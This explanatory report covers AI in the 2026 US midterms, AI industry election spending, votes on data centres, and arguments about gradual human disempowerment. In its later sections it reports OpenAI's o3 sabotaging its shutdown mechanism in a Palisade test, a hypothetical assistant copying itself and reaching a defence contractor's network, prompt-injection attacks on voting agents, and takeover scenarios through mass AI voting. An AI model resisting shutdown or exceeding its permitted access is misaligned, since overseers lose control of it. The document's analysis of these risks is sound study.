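In the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, campaigns used AI outside experiments, to make adverts and to hold text-message conversations with voters. The AI industry also spent heavily on candidates to shape the rules for AI, but that spending did not depend on AI having any political skill. Nobody has shown that the campaigns' use of AI or the industry's spending decided a race.

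### AI-made adverts

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, estimates that campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on AI-made adverts. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* reports that over 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost.

The true total is probably higher. The Wesleyan Media Project finds AI adverts through disclaimers, through news reports, or because its staff recognise the pictures as artificial (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Federal law doesn't require a disclaimer, and 78% of the spending the group had identified by September went on adverts without one.

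These figures estimate what sponsors paid to run the adverts. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans said AI made commercials cheaper and easier to produce. But AI doesn't make airtime cheaper. If a campaign spends $50,000 making an advert and $950,000 showing it, free production would let it show the advert only about 5% more often.

Many of the adverts were obviously artificial. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, released one that showed his opponent Abdul El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians hiding inside a Trojan horse. El-Sayed won. A Texan programmer told NHPR that he remembered thinking such adverts were "so clearly fake", but he couldn't remember what was in them.

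### Conversations by text message

KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) reports that a person usually writes a campaign's first text, and an AI trained to sound like the candidate takes over if the voter replies. Vector Political, which sells this service, says that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more messages. By these figures, a campaign has a long conversation with 0.5% to 2% of the people it texts.

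The most prominent example was the April 2026 election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that a Democratic-aligned group hired the firm Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. According to Deseret News (2026), Convos messaged more than a million voters and had over 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks. The group's candidate, Chris Taylor, won by a large margin.

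Even if 10,000 conversations had each switched a vote, the margin would have changed by only 20,000 votes. If one in 20 had done so, it would have changed by 1,000.

By the autumn, a growing number of campaigns were trying the method, including that of Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia. He wanted to block unpopular data centres and told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026).

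The firms report how many conversations they held but have not published how many votes these won. A campaign could measure part of the effect by not texting a random group of voters and comparing turnout afterwards. Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* reports tests of this kind with letters to voters. One type of letter raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points, while the estimate for another was 0.1 points, too small to interpret.

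An experiment needs about 96,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.6-point effect on turnout when a third of them would vote anyway. A firm that texts a million voters could easily run one. The firm would have a harder time finding out whether the texts changed whom people voted for, because ballots are secret and it would have to rely on a survey.

Voters can also consult chatbots without any campaign's involvement. In May, 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). The Pew Research Center found in October that only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If every chatbot had moved these users two points towards the same party, average opinion among adults would have shifted by 0.16 points.

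The real effect was probably smaller, because people seem to ask chatbots mainly for facts. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, describe research in which people asked factual questions, such as the date of the election, far more often than they asked whom to support. Macdonald (2026) reports that a University of Toronto chatbot that explained party positions improved voters' understanding but had little effect on which party they preferred. Wrong facts could still lead to lost votes. In one audit that Bode and Groome cite, chatbots correctly answered about 92% to 95% of questions about how, when and where to vote.

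### The AI industry's money

A *super PAC* is a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

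*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' own figures, reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, are higher, at more than $63 million for Public First and at least $54 million for Leading the Future, which also spent on a governor's race in Florida.

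Their biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted despite spending less, but the winner wasn't an opponent of regulation.

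It is also unclear whether the attack hurt Bores. In November 2025, Weigel (2025) noted in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores had been far from leading the race when Leading the Future made him its first target, and that the attention helped his campaign. Without the attack, he might have won or finished well below second place.

In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

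Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that most of the networks' adverts avoided the subject of AI. The money may still have had effects that don't appear in election results, such as giving the donors access to new lawmakers or deterring politicians from proposing AI laws. But that influence isn't guaranteed. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI regulations that its donors opposed.

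### The votes on data centres

Voters could also decide directly whether to accept the AI industry in their area. Stan counted 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, 40 of which went against the industry. Other counts range up to 47 measures, partly because some places reported late. In every count, the industry won only once, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Voters there rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

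The successful measures ranged from bans to limits on energy use and requirements for public approval. The industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to a campaign group cited in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). If that is even roughly right, the extra spending did little to change people's minds about what they wanted built nearby.

These votes don't represent the whole country. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count only 265,967 votes on the local measures, 77% of them for restrictions. Citizens proposed more than half of the measures, so the votes took place where opposition was already organised. But opposition extended beyond those places. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

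The results show that voters can still restrict a resource that AI's owners need in order to expand. They don't show how persuasive AI is, because the measures tested what people thought of the industry's buildings.

### Why wins and losses don't measure an effect

Democrats had a very good year in 2026, so the Republican losses don't show that AI adverts don't work. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes a national swing that carried Democrats to victory even in Texas and South Carolina. In such a year, a campaign tool used mainly by Republicans would have had a poor record even if it won them some votes.

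A single election result is weak evidence of whether deepfakes win elections, as the Senate race in Texas shows. During the Republican primary, an advert supporting Ken Paxton used AI to show his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and Paxton won. His campaign and its supporters then made several deepfakes of the Democrat James Talarico, but Paxton lost in November.

Comparing many races doesn't solve the problem if some kinds of candidate use AI more than others. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran AI detectors on the websites, emails and posts of American candidates from 2023 to 2025. AI content increased over the period, and incumbents' campaigns produced significantly less of it than challengers' did. Incumbents usually win, so AI use will tend to be associated with defeat even if it has no effect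 on the result.

Candidates who use AI can win less often than those who don't, even if AI has no effect, because challengers use it more than office-holders do. Suppose 100 office-holders each have a 90% chance of winning and their 100 challengers each have a 10% chance, whether or not they use AI. If 20 office-holders and 40 challengers use it, 22 of the 60 users should win (37%), compared with 78 of the 140 non-users (56%).

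Super PACs look more influential than they are when they back people who would win anyway. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, compared with ten of 17 for Public First, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

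To measure an effect, researchers need to know what would have happened without the AI. The best method is to randomly choose which voters or districts see an advert. Failing that, researchers could compare candidates of the same party in similar districts and check whether those who used AI did better than expected from earlier results. Any effect in 2026 would have been perhaps a percentage point or less, while national politics moved some states by much more.

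### A fake recording in Slovakia

The same problem arose in Slovakia, where many people thought a deepfake had decided a national election. Two days before the vote in September 2023, a fake recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with a journalist. Slovak law banned campaigning that close to the vote, which made the recording harder to answer. His party got 18% of the vote and lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, which got 23%.

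In *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argue that this account overstates the recording's effect. Slovak politicians were already spreading disinformation without AI, and many voters already distrusted their institutions. To produce the five-point gap by itself, the recording would have had to switch about one voter in 40 from one party to the other. Nobody can rule out a smaller effect, because no one knows how people who heard the recording would otherwise have voted.

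### AI candidates and officials

So far, AI has been a tool for human candidates. A few people have offered voters an AI as the candidate, but in each case a person would have held the office.

In April 2018, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, as the "AI Mayor". His posters showed a robot, and he promised to use AI to analyse the city's policies. Japanese law allows only Japanese nationals to be mayor, so Matsuda himself would have had the power to sign documents and been accountable for the results. He got about 4,000 votes, or 9%, and came last of three candidates.

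"AI Steve" appeared on the ballot in Brighton Pavilion at Britain's 2024 general election, but the legal candidate was Steve Endacott, a businessman. Voters could discuss policy with an AI version of him at any hour, and he promised to vote in Parliament as a panel of local people decided. That promise was not legally binding, because British MPs may vote however they like. AI Steve got 179 votes, about 0.3%, and finished last.

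We can learn little from these results about how voters would treat a highly capable AI. Both men were outsiders running against established politicians, and most people had no evidence that the candidates' software could govern. Matsuda also faced only two opponents, so his larger share doesn't mean that Japanese voters are more supportive of AI.

Albania gave an AI a government title without a separate public vote. In September 2025, four months after winning an election, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that a virtual assistant called Diella would become the minister for public procurement. He said it would make government contracts free of corruption. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so legal authority stayed with him. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional and protested in parliament during Diella's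 video address.

The people who build an AI minister, choose its data or carry out its decisions can still take bribes, even though the AI itself has no use for them. In December 2025, a court placed the head of the state agency that developed the AI minister Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging contracts.

If a mayor approved all of an AI's recommendations without reading them, the AI would in effect run the city without ever being on the ballot. This could happen gradually. The law would still hold the mayor responsible, and voters could still remove her.

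### Could AI outvote people?

AI would have a much greater advantage if it could vote. Democracies give each adult one vote, and people take about 18 years to raise a new voter. If every copy of an AI also had a vote, whoever could make the most copies could win every election. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom discuss this problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021).

Suppose 1,000 AI systems had votes and their number doubled every day. After 18 days there would be about 262 million of them, more than all the American citizens old enough to vote, so they could win an election without persuading any humans.

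The cost of compute would do little to limit the number of AI votes. An AI voter might run for only a few minutes, whereas an AI worker has to run for as long as its job takes. If each vote cost ten cents in compute, 100 million votes would cost $10 million, less than half of what the two AI networks spent on the Bores primary.

If the copies obeyed an owner, the owner would control all those votes. Something similar happened on a small scale in Newark, Delaware, which used to let companies that owned property vote in town referendums. One property manager voted 31 times through companies the manager controlled, and the city then changed its rules. If the copies pursued goals of their own, people would lose control of the government altogether.

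This is the clearest way for AI to be decisive in the strict sense, because no human advantage in money, arguments or popularity could make up for an unlimited supply of votes. But it requires a change in the law. No country lets AI vote or hold elected office. In the United States, a member of the House must be at least 25 and have been a citizen for seven years, and Britain and Japan also limit candidacy to people with particular nationalities. (Whether AI may own property is a separate question.)

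Human voters and their representatives would have to make that change. Most would have an obvious reason to refuse, but a party might be tempted to agree if it expected the new voters to support it.

The simplest answer is to keep the rule that only people vote. But Shulman and Bostrom take seriously the possibility that some AI systems will have interests that matter morally, in which case it might be wrong to give them no say. A society that wanted to include them would need to limit either the copying of AI systems or the principle of one vote each.

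All the copies of an AI could share one vote, so that making more copies would not add votes. But copies can learn different things and come to disagree, and officials would have to decide when a copy had changed enough to deserve its own vote. An owner could get around the rule by making small changes to every copy. A government could instead license copying, but it would have to detect secret copies. An 18-year waiting period would only delay the problem, since a million copies made today would all become eligible to vote on the same day.

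AI could also take part without having votes of its own. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies AI agents that represent individual citizens on many separate policies. In a test with data from Brazil, AI models predicted people's choices between proposals better than a rule that assumed everyone backed their own side's candidate on everything. If such agents voted on citizens' behalf, the number of votes would still depend on the number of people. But Gudiño-Rosero also studies attacks in which someone hides instructions in a text to change the agents' conclusions, so the votes might not always reflect what the citizens wanted.

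Finally, a constitution could give AI voters a fixed share of seats, regardless of how many AI voters there were. If they had ten seats out of 100, extra copies of an AI would take influence only from other AI voters. But if the other 90 seats split 46 to 44, the members holding the ten AI seats would decide which side governed.

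## Would citizens keep political power if their work were not needed?

Human votes could come to matter less even if AI never gets a vote. A government that doesn't need its citizens to work, pay taxes or serve in the army has less reason to do what they want, and may find it easier to ignore them. This is the last premise of the displacement argument. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue for it in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

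### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and governments give people much of what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because the systems depend on them. A government wants healthy, educated workers because they produce tax revenue, and it needs soldiers who obey and officials who carry out its laws. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people even more than elections do, though it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

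AI could end governments' dependence on their citizens. If AI systems do most of the work, taxes on AI profits can replace taxes on pay. Software can process benefit claims and draft laws, and drones can patrol the streets. Governments may feel they have to make these changes because rival states are making them, as in the selection argument. Once they have done so, they can neglect their citizens with fewer consequences.

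Something similar could happen to culture. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with the communities that believed in it. If AI produced and spread most of what people read and watched, a harmful idea could keep spreading even if its human followers fared very badly.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy part of society would correct the others. If a government taxed AI companies and gave the money to people who had lost their pay, they argue, those people would become more dependent on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Suppose a household earns $50,000 and pays $10,000 in tax. If it stops working, the government loses $10,000. If AI takes the household's jobs and the government pays it $40,000 instead, the household has as much to spend as before, but the government would now save $40,000 by cutting it off. Companies that grew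 rich from AI could also spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and make the government less willing to tax them.

Citizens could lose influence even if every AI system did its job well and disobeyed no one. *Alignment* means making an AI system do what its developers or users want. One aligned system might lobby against a tax because its company asked it to, and another might replace a ministry's staff because the minister wanted to save money. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system separately isn't enough to prevent this loss of influence. They think that, in the worst case, people could permanently lose control and even die out if AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

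### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares income from AI to income from oil. A *rentier state* is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on its citizens' work. Drago and Laine argue that such states have little financial reason to educate their people, and that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will have just as little.

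Suppose a training course costs the government $10,000 and raises a worker's lifetime taxes by $15,000. The government gains $5,000 even if it doesn't care about her. If AI can do her new job more cheaply, the course brings in no tax and the government loses $10,000. She will then get the training only if somebody in power wants her to have it or needs her vote.

Most rich countries are a long way from this. According to Drago and Laine, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They expect AI's effect to be stronger than oil's once it arrives. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and government offices, and they have a reason to develop other industries because their oil will run out.

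Rivals may be able to match an AI model within months, as Goldstein and Salib argue, whereas nobody can copy an oil field. This difference might help citizens, since competition could pass much of the gain from AI on to customers. But governments still wouldn't need workers, because they could tax land, energy or chips instead of wages.

### Does oil make countries less democratic?

The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for differences such as income and religion. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some evidence that oil revenue lets rulers keep taxes low and buy support, and that it pays for repression.

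But oil states may have been undemocratic for other reasons. Suppose one country scores 2 out of 10 for democracy both before and after it finds oil, and another scores 8 throughout and never finds any. Comparing the two would make oil seem to lower the score by six points, even though the first country's score did not change when it found oil.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, using records from as early as 1800. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and many of their tests linked greater reliance to more democracy. Because a country whose level of democracy stayed the same might have become a democracy without oil, they also compared resource-rich countries with others in the same region.

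Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that studying a very long period as a whole hides a change in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the income from oil in developing countries. Ross and Andersen argue that after governments took control of that income, oil did make autocracies less likely to become democracies. If so, it matters a great deal whether AI profits go to the government, local owners or companies abroad.

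Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. The best-known example is Norway, which had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil. It put its oil revenue into a public fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen.

The Gulf monarchies have also shared much of their oil wealth, without giving citizens comparable power. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute this generosity to rulers' fear of revolt. They compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same income per person from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's rulers kept most of the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

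People can therefore receive a good income from a government that doesn't need their taxes, even if they have little say in how it governs. The evidence that oil destroys established democracies is weak, which is encouraging because several of the countries that lead in AI are established democracies. But Norway, an oil-rich democracy, still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources, and Norwegians still staff its army, courts and tax offices. No oil state has been able to do without its people altogether, so this evidence can't show what would happen if a government could.

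### Why elites gave people the vote

In nineteenth-century Europe, small elites gave the vote to people who were likely to use it to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites did so mainly to prevent revolution. A promise of money wasn't enough, because the elite could stop paying once the unrest ended. The vote made the promise believable by letting the poor set future taxes.

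Britain fits this account well. Years of riots preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". More riots preceded the reform of 1867, which gave workers a majority of the votes in urban constituencies. Taxes then rose from 8% of national income in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900.

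Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, describe the elite's choice with a simple model. The elite doesn't know whether a revolution is coming, and shares power if

q > 1 − (D/A) × [1 − β(1 − p)]/(1 − β).

Here q is the elite's estimate of the chance of a revolution this year, and p is the chance it expects in each later year. A is the elite's yearly income if it rules alone, and D is its yearly income in a democracy. It gets nothing after a revolution. The elite values a dollar next year as much as β dollars today.

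Suppose the elite earns $100 if it rules alone and $80 in a democracy, and β is 0.95. If the elite expects no risk of revolution after this year, it shares power only if this year's risk is above 20%. If it expects a 1% risk in every later year, it shares power once this year's risk exceeds about 5%, because democracy would remove the later risks too.

To test the theory, Aidt and Jensen looked at whether European countries extended the vote after revolutions in neighbouring countries between 1820 and 1938. Riots at home would have been a worse measure of the threat of revolution, because the same crisis might cause both riots and reform. Foreign revolutions predicted reform, even after the researchers accounted for income, education, trade and other differences. For example, Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark,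 Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and Germany.

Violence may have worked less directly than this suggests. Aidt and Franck found that in the British reform of 1832, political violence affected the general election of 1831, which reformers had to win. But when members of Parliament voted on the bill itself, they responded to peaceful meetings, demonstrations and petitions.

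This research supports only part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. It suggests that ordinary people got the vote because they were dangerous, and people whose work had lost its value could still protest in large numbers. But being useful can also make people dangerous, because workers can strike, as they did before Sweden's reform of 1909. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that wars led to reform, which fits the idea that governments make concessions when they need soldiers.

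Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British women got the vote mainly because attitudes changed, rather than through fear of revolution. Campaigners bombed railway stations but never came close to starting a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that values could decide the matter because giving women the vote moved little money from rich to poor. If so, AI's owners might respect everyone's right to vote as long as voters didn't tax them heavily.

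The theory also explains only how people gained the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that nobody can take it away again, but this has happened. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but in 1850 the government took the vote from 2.8 million men, and a coup followed a year later. People in today's democracies start with more protection, including established parties and courts.

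Finally, rulers who feared revolt didn't always share power. South Korea redistributed half its farmland around 1949, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter of its farmland over the next few years, partly from fear of communism. Acemoglu and Robinson think the resulting equality helped delay democracy in both places. A government rich from AI could likewise pay people generously so that they don't demand a say in government.

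### Soldiers who can refuse

A government that no longer needs its citizens' work and taxes may still need some of them to control the rest. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a dictator has to keep his army and police on his side, since they can overthrow him or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse an order to shoot. In Germany in 1918 and 1919, parts of the army revolted, leaving the old elite little choice but to accept democracy.

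Suppose a ruler needs 50,000 soldiers to put down protests in the capital, but only one in a hundred is willing to fire on a crowd. That leaves 500 reliable soldiers, too few to hold the city. If drones could do the same job with 200 operators, the ruler could choose them all from those 500. The other 49,500 soldiers' refusal to fire would then no longer stop the ruler, even though no soldier's attitude had changed.

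Automated forces would therefore weaken the protection that seems to have mattered most in the history of the vote. AI could also help a government watch everyone and arrest the organisers of a protest before it begins. In Aidt and Jensen's formula, this would lower both the current and future risk of revolution. If that risk fell to zero, the elite in the example would keep its $100 and never share power.

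This step is still conjecture, because no government has replaced most of its soldiers and police with machines. Protesters might also use AI. And the elite would have to trust whoever controlled the machines, because a few operators could agree on a coup more easily than 50,000 soldiers could.

### Would the owners stay in charge?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum essay about Kulveit and colleagues' paper, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. People would still own the companies, land and machines, so they would receive the income from AI's work, though inequality between them could be extreme. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between copies might push those wages down to the cost of the compute they ran on, and governments could tax what AI earned.

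The owners would also have superhuman advisers. If a company or a state were about to lose control of its future, an honest AI could warn its leaders and help them reach an agreement with their rivals. The essay's author finds it hard to see why a few dozen powerful people would compete until they had lost everything. The author guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

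Kulveit and his co-authors answer several of these points in the comments. Property has value only while the state enforces the owner's rights, so people who live on investments depend on the state more than before. A worker who loses her savings today can still earn a living, but someone who can't work might starve. Many people also can't invest where the largest gains are. When the comments appeared, most Americans and Canadians could not legally buy shares in some of the leading AI companies. The essay's author replies that rules like these would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest, not transfer it to AI.

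Formal ownership may not bring control either. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI systems in a ministry or company to serve the institution, while the person nominally in charge approves what the systems propose. Another commenter objects that Parliament's supporters beheaded one British king and overthrew another, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of power. The monarchy also kept its palaces, so even if the comparison holds, it suggests that people could lose power and still live well.

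Good advice may not be enough, because leaders already ignore it. They may also prefer a deal that makes them rich for a century and leaves AI in control afterwards. Even when all sides would gain from cooperating, they can fail to agree on how to divide the benefits.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes how honest AI advisers might disappear. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them, and companies might stop selling models that criticise their products. People who still wanted the truth would become a minority whom others dismissed as hostile. The author found this scenario more convincing than expected, but still thinks companies would want truthful models for their own use.

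A citizen with no shares and an ineffective vote loses her influence whichever side of this dispute is right. A small group of people could hold nearly all the power if AI remains an agent acting for its owners, and even they could lose it if AI becomes an independent actor. The essay's argument that a gradual process gives people time to notice and respond is more reassuring for her. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this argument, because the same process could weaken the elections, protests and public debate through which people would respond.

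### Do pensioners show that votes are enough?

Pensioners seem to be a counterexample to this argument. Most don't work, and their pensions and health care cost governments a great deal, yet politicians court them. Britain's policy, for instance, is to raise the state pension each year by price inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest. If governments served only people who were useful to them, pensioners should do much worse.

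This is good evidence that a group can protect its income with votes after its work has ended. People without jobs might do even better under human-level AI because they could be a majority of voters, and an economy with more output could support them more easily. Suppose an economy produces $100 per adult and AI raises this to $1,000. Giving every adult $50 would then take 5% of all income instead of half.

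But pensioners have advantages that a permanently jobless population might lack. They worked and paid taxes for decades, so others feel they have earned their pensions. Today's workers also expect to grow old, and many would have to support their parents if the state didn't. The owners of AI companies might not expect to ever need the payments they fund.

More importantly, pensioners live in countries that still need workers. The soldiers who would have to enforce the cancellation of an election have retired parents, and the officials who pay pensions hope to receive one themselves. Pensioners show that a minority can keep political power without economic leverage when most other people still have that leverage, but nobody has seen whether votes are enough when almost no one has it.

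A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a different point, that old people lose most of their influence well before they die, as they leave work and lose touch with the people who shape culture. This seems right about running a company or setting a fashion, but much less so about elections. It also describes a fairly mild disempowerment, in which people keep their income and their vote but others make most of the decisions.

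### What would count against the argument?

There is good historical evidence that rulers share power when they fear revolt. There is also some evidence that income that doesn't depend on their citizens helps autocrats stay in power, though researchers still dispute this. Nobody has directly tested whether an established democracy would survive full automation, or whether people's losses of influence in the economy, culture and government would reinforce each other, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

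Their argument would look weaker if governments came to rely on AI companies for most of their revenue and voters could still raise taxes on those companies. Researchers should follow the same countries before and after the change, because the oil studies show that comparing different countries at a single time can be misleading. Generous benefits alone would prove little, since the Gulf monarchies pay them too. It would be stronger evidence if governments still left office after losing elections and courts could still stop them from using automated police against their opponents.

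The local votes against data centres in November 2026 show that wealth from AI had not yet overridden local democracy, but those voters' work was still needed.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much AI spends without supervision and how complicated laws become. Increases would show that people were handing decisions to AI, but people might be doing so because AI decided well. To support the stronger claim that even owners would lose control, researchers would need to find shareholders or ministers who tried and failed to change what their AI systems were doing.

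## Under what conditions do human institutions keep their influence?

A minister who wants to change what her department's AI systems do needs systems that obey her and a legal right to give the order. She also needs voters to keep her in office and tax revenue to pay for her plans. Human influence over an economy run largely by AI therefore depends on several conditions at once. AI systems have to follow the people they act for, enough people have to own capital, and the law has to bind firms that AI runs. People have to keep the vote and public office, states have to be able to tax capital, and people may have to make some decisions themselves.

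### AI systems that follow the people they act for

If an AI agent does what its owner wants, the gains go to a person whom others can tax, sue or outvote. An agent with aims of its own may withhold the gains from its owner and everyone else.

AI systems don't always obey. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when the researchers told it to let "the machine", rather than "yourself", be shut down. The test was artificial and the model is old, so we can't infer how often newer agents disobey. Still, it is worrying that such a small change in wording mattered.

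Even an obedient agent has to interpret its instructions. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares this to judging. A judge starts with statutes and earlier cases, but when these support more than one outcome, she has to choose on grounds such as fairness or policy. An agent told to keep costs down faces a similar choice when the cheapest supplier exploits a gap in safety law. Judges also have to give reasons, which guide and limit later judges. Caputo hopes that similar methods could constrain AI, but notes that precedent doesn't bind judges absolutely. When courts depart from what the public wants, voters can elect lawmakers who change the law, and people would need a comparable way to overrule AI.

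An obedient AI also benefits only the people it obeys. If a hundred shareholders own all the agents, everyone else could lose their income even if the agents follow orders perfectly.

### Capital that people own and can live on

People whose work pays little could live on income from capital, such as shares, machines and buildings. To receive $40,000 a year, a household needs $800,000 of capital at a 5% return, or $200,000 if AI raises returns to 20%.

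Most households have much less. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. A cheap house isn't used to make chips or robots, so its owner would probably gain little from automation.

Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep growing. In the past, buying more machines made workers relatively scarce, which partly corrected the gap by raising wages and lowering returns on capital. If robots can operate the machines, this correction stops. The rich also tend to save more and can buy into promising companies that are closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

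Differences in saving and returns compound over time. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 10% a year on it and saves four-fifths of that income, while another has $100,000, earns 7% and saves a fifth. The richer family starts with 100 times as much wealth and has about 2,300 times as much after 50 years. The poorer family's wealth doubles over the same period, so it loses influence without becoming poorer. But its $100,000 earns only $7,000 in the first year, which is too little to live on without a job.

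Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that the owners of capital would end up with all income. That would require either machines that replace people perfectly in every task or investors who keep adding capital without limit. Investors will add capital only while it earns enough. If savers want a 3% annual return and AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because newer models replace it, each additional machine has to earn 33% a year, however many already exist. Albrecht suggests that capital's share might rise to 70% or 80% of income and stop there.

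He is right that easier automation doesn't by itself reduce labour's share of income to zero. But this hardly weakens the case for wider ownership of capital. If 80% of income goes to capital, people who own none have to compete for the other 20%.

Governments could spread ownership before work loses its value. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, discuss sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, and universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in AI companies. Both act as insurance because the shares pay the most if AI takes over most work. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares earn little, but people still have their wages.

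Trammell and Patel would also tax large inheritances and add to small ones. They warn that a family that spent its capital could never earn it back from wages, so the law might have to limit how fast people spend their capital. A state fund avoids this problem, but the government would then control the shares and could stop the payments, as in a rentier state, more easily than it could take away shares held in people's own names.

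### Laws that bind firms run by AI

Courts can protect people from AI-run firms only if they can work out who did what. In an example from Arbel and colleagues, a man asks his AI assistant to speed up his internet connection. It starts 17 copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others reports approving the connection.

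Arbel and colleagues think the law must link each action to a responsible person and identify the group of AI systems whose shared goals led to it. Otherwise, a penalty may fall on systems that had nothing to do with the harm, and the ones that caused it have no reason to change.

Their *A-corps*, AI-run companies with human owners, are meant to solve this. Each A-corp would have a secret digital key. The AI manager holding the key could give other agents limited permissions, such as to read network settings or spend up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check the permission before accepting an order. Investigators could then trace any action to the A-corp and its owner.

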